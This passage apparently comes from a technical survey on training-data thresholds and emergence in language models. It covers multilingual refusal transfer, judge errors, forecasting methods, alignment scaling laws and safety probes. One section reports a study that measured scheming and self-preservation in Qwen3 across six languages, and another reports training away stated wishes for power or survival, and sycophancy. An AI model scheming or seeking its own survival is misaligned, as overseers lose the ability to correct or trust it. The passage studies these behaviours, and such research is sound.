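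Coverage depends on the model as well as the language. Swahili is the clearest example. Oppong and colleagues found that it retained 27% of the English refusal direction in Llama but about −1% in Qwen2.5. Qin and colleagues' method made Llama 3 safe in Swahili, while Qwen3 often couldn't produce a valid Swahili answer. The studies used different versions of the models, but their agreement suggests that a Swahili threshold measured in one model family won't hold in the other.

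Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the amount of text in a language matters or its share of the data. They pretrained models with 1.1 and 3 billion weights on 30 languages in two ways:

- With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, more English meant less of everything else. The average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the data, and then got worse.
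- With the other languages fixed at 90 billion tokens, the researchers added English on top. Even when English made up 60% of the data, the loss on the other languages hardly changed.

The amount of text therefore mattered more than its share, which is good news for languages that will never make up much of the web. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that more English does no harm as long as the other languages have enough tokens. But they measured an average over many languages, so their results don't show how many tokens any one language needs. A low loss also doesn't guarantee safe behavior.

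Similarity between languages is a less dependable guide. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Yet after training on Latvian, attacks succeeded 18% of the time in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set, and only 12% of the time in French, where the rate had been higher before training. Shaham and colleagues found no strong effect of similarity among seven Slavic languages. Foroutan and colleagues found that Russian pretraining text helped related languages slightly more than English text did, but only when those languages had very little text of their own.

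Behaviors other than refusal can also vary by language. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing aligned. One language model played out scenarios with Qwen in six languages, and another scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on five behaviors:

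| Language | Average score | Average without self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| English | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Portuguese | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Vietnamese | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The average for the last four languages is 34% higher than for English and Chinese, which Truong and colleagues estimate make up most of the pretraining data. The gap falls to 18% when one behavior, self-preservation, is excluded. Self-preservation scored 4.4 in Vietnamese and 3.4 in Spanish, but 1.0 in both Arabic and English.

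The evidence that coverage is responsible is weak. Truong and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test treats the five scores in each language as independent evidence, and there are only six languages. If scores had nothing to do with coverage, English and Chinese would be the two lowest by chance one time in 15. English and Chinese may also have received more alignment data, and the study can't separate the effect of that from the effect of pretraining coverage. It also compares only two groups of languages, so it can't show a threshold.

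Comparing studies is harder still because researchers define "low-resource" differently. Truong and colleagues put Spanish in their medium- to low-resource group. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Spanish as high-resource but Polish as low-resource, and Miao and colleagues count every language except English as "non-high-resource", including Chinese. A threshold reported for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the languages and, ideally, the number of pretraining tokens in each.

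### Thresholds created by translation and judges

Most multilingual tests use translated English requests, and another model usually scores the answers. Errors in either step can shift the measured threshold or create a false one. For example, Qin and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it is unsafe or invalid. After their training, Qwen3-8B still failed 63.8% of the time in Swahili, but invalid answers made up 57.1 of those percentage points and unsafe answers only 6.7. A reader who took the total as harmful compliance would conclude that the model needed far more safety data, but its main problem was weak Swahili.

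A judge that reads a language poorly can cause the opposite error by missing harmful answers. The table shows an invented model in a language where 30% of its answers are always invalid:

| Safety examples in the language | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers found by a judge that misses half | Unsafe and invalid answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| 100 | 36% | 18% | 66% |
| 300 | 18% | 9% | 48% |
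| 1,000 | 8% | 4% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 1.5% | 33% |

To get the failure rate below 10%, a developer actually needs 1,000 examples. The model would pass at 300 examples with the weak judge and would never pass on the combined score. If the judge was accurate in English, the developer would also wrongly conclude that this language needs less data than English.

Researchers rarely check their judges in the languages where errors are most likely. Shaham and colleagues found 75% to 80% agreement between their judge and human raters in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, but they also used the judge for Swahili and Estonian without that comparison. Truong and colleagues had language instructors check ten translated samples, in Chinese and Spanish only. Wang and colleagues translated answers back into English so the judge could score them in its best language, but a bad translation can make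 a harmful answer look harmless. Qin and colleagues scored the same answers with three different judges, which ranked the training methods consistently. This agreement supports the ranking, but all three judges could still misjudge the same low-resource language.

Translation also affects the training data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 translated preference examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A threshold could therefore be five times higher for unfiltered translations than for filtered ones, even if the behavior is equally hard to learn.

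Some harms have no English example to translate. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translated benchmarks often miss harms rooted in a particular culture, and cite a model that recommended toxic local products in Hausa as if they were safe. A model can pass its threshold on translated requests even if its alignment data doesn't cover the questions that speakers of the language actually ask.

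## Can a threshold be predicted before it is reached?

Most of the formulas described so far explain thresholds that researchers had already observed. For example, Aoyama and colleagues developed an equation for induction heads whose predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed amounts of text, but they fitted it to the same training runs. The constants in the power law for critical mixing ratios also come from fitting.

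A held-out test is more demanding. Researchers leave out some of their results, fit a formula to the others, and check whether it predicts the ones they left out. They can still adjust the method until it works, because they already have the left-out results. In a true forecast, they write down the prediction before anyone has run the experiment.

### Fine-tuning weak models to learn about stronger ones

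Snell and colleagues try to predict when language models will begin to beat chance on a task, using only models that are still guessing. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models do it, and that more fine-tuning examples let still weaker models do it:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when the prompt contains a few examples.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
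3. For each amount D, find the turning point E, the pretraining loss at which fine-tuned models begin to beat chance.
4. Fit a curve to the way E moves: E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt. This gives the turning point without fine-tuning.

(In practice they fit steps 3 and 4 together.) In an invented case, k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.7:

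| Examples | Turning point (pretraining loss) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 1.93 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.78 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can measure only the first two rows, because that model still performs at chance after 100 examples. Extending the curve gives the forecast of 1.78. The curve also gives a kind of data threshold, since the current model should begin to beat chance at about 400 examples.

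Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3 billion weights and compared the result with models of 7 and 13 billion. The error was below 0.1 in loss on all four tasks. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how far ahead the method worked:

| Task | Compute needed to beat chance, relative to the models used |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| School math | 3.9 times |
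| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 isn't small, because the turning points for MMLU and school math are only 0.17 apart. The larger models in these tests also already existed and were held out. The researchers compared two curve shapes on the same four tasks, and the one they used generally did better, so hindsight may have improved the predictions a little.

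Their one real forecast concerns APPS, a difficult coding test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve its problems at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, and a model of the predicted size would have a loss 0.15 lower. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss at which the ability appears would change the predicted model size by nearly a factor of three. Nobody can check the forecast without training a much larger model on the same data.

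No one seems to have published an independent test of the method on newer models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability the model already has or makes the ability appear sooner.

### Forecasts fixed before the run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) wrote down forecasts before the training runs took place. They predicted the training step at which two-layer transformers, trained on an artificial language, would learn to continue repeated patterns, an ability called induction. Howe watched for the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token as an early sign, because induction depends on such a head.

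In 30 networks that differed only in their random seed, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the early sign. Before training new networks, Howe predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the sign. The prediction held for all 10 wider networks trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different artificial language.

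The earlier rule stopped working when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, which more than doubled the gap between the sign and the ability. But across 80 runs, the sign consistently appeared about 84% of the way to the ability. A new rule based on that proportion was right for all five networks tested at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

Howe also built a language in which the previous-token head is useful for other reasons. There the early sign appeared in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the behavior itself, removed the false alarms.

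These are the best forecasts of a sudden change so far, but they predict training time in tiny networks and require a known precursor, which most abilities that worry safety researchers lack. Each forecast also applies only to a single run, because the timing varies between seeds, as Baherwani and colleagues found.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) registered a prediction, before scoring, that restraint in giving advice would emerge between the mini and standard versions of GPT-5.4, and between Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion weights. The prediction failed. For GPT-5.4, the difference was 0.05, when at least 0.50 was required. A different trait, emotional calibration, emerged more consistently, at steps that varied by model family.

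### When enough links join up

Percolation theory, from physics, gives a formula for where a threshold should lie. It describes what happens when someone adds links at random between many separate points. At first the links form small clusters. Around a critical number of links, the clusters begin to merge into one that contains a large share of the points.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply this to learning which concepts go together. In their small example, a model has seen four pairs of things and properties:

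| | Walks | Is stoic | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | seen | seen | |
| Lawyer | seen | | |
| Telephone | | | seen |

The model has never seen a stoic lawyer, but it can infer that the pair makes sense from a chain of links: lawyers walk, men walk, and men can be stoic. No chain connects "lawyer" to "rings". The four links connect five of the nine possible pairs. One more link between the two clusters, such as a man who rings, would connect all nine.

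For large random graphs, the critical number of links is

critical links ≈ √(things × properties)

The main experiment used 900 things and 18,000 properties, which puts the predicted threshold at about 4,000 links out of 16 million possible pairs. The experiment split both lists into ten separate classes, but this doesn't change the total. Four times as many properties should only double the threshold.

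They trained small transformers on a constant supply of new sentences, so more training steps also meant more data. When they varied the number of properties, the point at which the networks began to pair things with suitable new properties scaled with the square root of that number, as the theory predicts. The same scaling held for a continuous metric, the probability that the network assigned to suitable properties.

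The measured threshold did not match the prediction on a harder task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. It rose as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much data instead of the predicted twice as much. With twice as many things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent.

The percolation theory was proposed to explain curves that had already been observed, so its agreement with them is not a forecast. Its formula gives how the threshold scales but not the number of sentences required, because a network may need many examples of a pair before the link counts. In percolation, the largest cluster also grows continuously, rather than jumping in size, once the number of links passes the critical value.

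If refusals spread along links in this way, a developer might need training data for far fewer combinations of topic and language. With 200 topics, each a combination of behavior and domain, and 60 languages, clusters would begin to merge when about 110 of the 12,000 possible pairs had training data. But connecting every topic to every language, directly or indirectly, takes at least 259 pairs, and more if the developer picks them at random. Nobody appears to have tested this on alignment data.

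### Which networks will grok

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye predict a threshold in model size. They trained small transformers of different sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime number p. At each size, they measured how long the network took to generalize and how long it took to memorize an equally large set of random labels. As in the account by Varma and colleagues, a network should grok only if it memorizes faster than it generalizes.

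Their fitted formulas show how the two speeds cross. For p = 113, they give:

| Weights in the network | Passes through the data to generalize | Passes to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 170 | 880 |
| 200,000 | 124 | 212 |
| 250,000 | 97 | 90 |
| 400,000 | 57 | 25 |

The crossing point is just under 250,000 weights. Across ten primes, the measured crossings almost perfectly ranked the sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988, but they were typically 48% too high. The size of the error also changed with the training settings, so researchers have to recalibrate for each setup. There were too few usable results to tell whether the method works for different starting weights and network depths.

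Measuring a crossing requires training networks on both sides of it, so the measurement is barely a prediction. Song and Ye went further by fitting their formulas on primes up to 139 and extending them to larger primes. The two curves cross again at very large network sizes, so the formulas predict that networks within a band of sizes will grok. The band narrows as p grows and should vanish at about p = 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193.

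The band did narrow. Five cases of consistent grokking appeared beyond 168, at primes of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The central estimate was therefore too low, though all five cases fall within the range. The result is of limited use to developers because it predicts whether generalization will be delayed, not how much data a network needs to generalize at all.

### The cost of reaching a safety target

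For alignment, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size N:

effort = a × N^α

If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale reanalyzed public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. Their developers had trained them first to recognize spam and then on attacks, texts that an automated search had altered to fool the classifiers. The target was an attack success rate of 10% or less.

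| Effort counted in | Exponent (95% interval) | Effect of doubling model size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 52% more |
| Training examples | −0.42 (−0.52 to −0.31) | 25% fewer |

Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more compute. Relative to pretraining compute, the amount needed fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This law describes how much training is needed to reach 10% attack success. It is not evidence of a jump, because gentle and steep curves can both cross 10%. Suppose attack success follows a falling version of the Hill formula, 1 / (1 + (n/n*)^k), where n is the amount of training. It reaches 10% at 9 × n* if k is 1, and at 1.3 × n* if k is 8. If n* grows as N^0.60, both amounts grow as N^0.60, although the transition has a width of 81 when k is 1 and 1.7 when k is 8. To tell the two curves apart, a researcher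 could compare the training needed to reach 20% and 5% at the same model size. Reaching 5% would take almost five times as much training as reaching 20% on the gentle curve, but only 1.2 times as much on the steep one.

Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes, which prevents anyone from choosing a method for its results, but the data already existed. A fit that left out the largest model gave a prediction interval containing that model's measured value, but runs vary so much that such an interval spans more than a factor of ten. The training procedure also changed with model size, from 60 rounds of attacks for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with a plausible range of −0.37 to 0.87.

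In a second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using one procedure for all sizes. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with the number of weights, N (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct stated wishes for things like power or survival grew as N^0.48. The result for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was too uncertain to classify. The one registered sycophancy run at 72 billion weights needed far more examples than the smaller models suggested, but two extra seeds needed only 128 to 256, as predicted. The forecast had seemed to fail because of a single unlucky run.

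The exponents also rose with model size. For false answers, a fit restricted to models with 7 billion weights or more gave 0.63. Canale shows that this is what happens when a behavior has several parts that grow at different rates. In an invented example, the easy cases cost 9 × N^0.3 and the hard ones N^1.2:

| Model size N | Easy cases | Hard cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
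| 10 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| 100 | 36 | 251 | 287 |

A power law fitted to the first two rows predicts a cost of 114 at N = 100, less than half the true figure. A developer who extrapolates from small models may therefore collect too little alignment data for a large one.

Canale then registered a replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights and fixed in advance what would count as success. Canale forecast only the broad pattern. Both exponents again came out below 1, although the result for stated wishes depended on the smallest model.

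### A checked forecast for safety monitors

No published forecast of how much alignment data a behavior needs appears to have been checked later on a larger model. The closest is a forecast for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag problems such as harmful requests. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labeled examples. They fitted formulas on the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for each larger one before measuring it.

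A probe's error here is the chance that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For their main type of probe, the formula is

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D × √N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of weights, B is a fitted constant, and the floor is the lowest error possible at that size. The floor itself falls as a power law in N. Half of the possible improvement comes at B/√N labels, so a model four times as large needs half as many.

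The predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured one in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. These predictions are good but not precise, since 0.02 is a large margin when the best probes on one task had an error of only about 0.06. Wu and Wei also predicted that, on a model with 32 billion weights, their main probe would overtake a simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

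The formula is less accurate about how much data a given model needs. On a test of telling true statements from false ones, it gives a halfway point of about 4,800 labels for a model with half a billion weights and 400 for one with 72 billion. Fitting each model separately gives 8,200 and 240.

Probes detect behavior rather than change it, so these numbers can't serve as estimates for refusal training. The curves are also very gradual. The formula is a Hill curve with k = 1, which has a transition width of 81, and the simpler probe's curve is even more gradual, with a width of about 1,300 on one family of models. Performance that changes this slowly is easier to forecast, and a developer who stops a little early gives up little performance.
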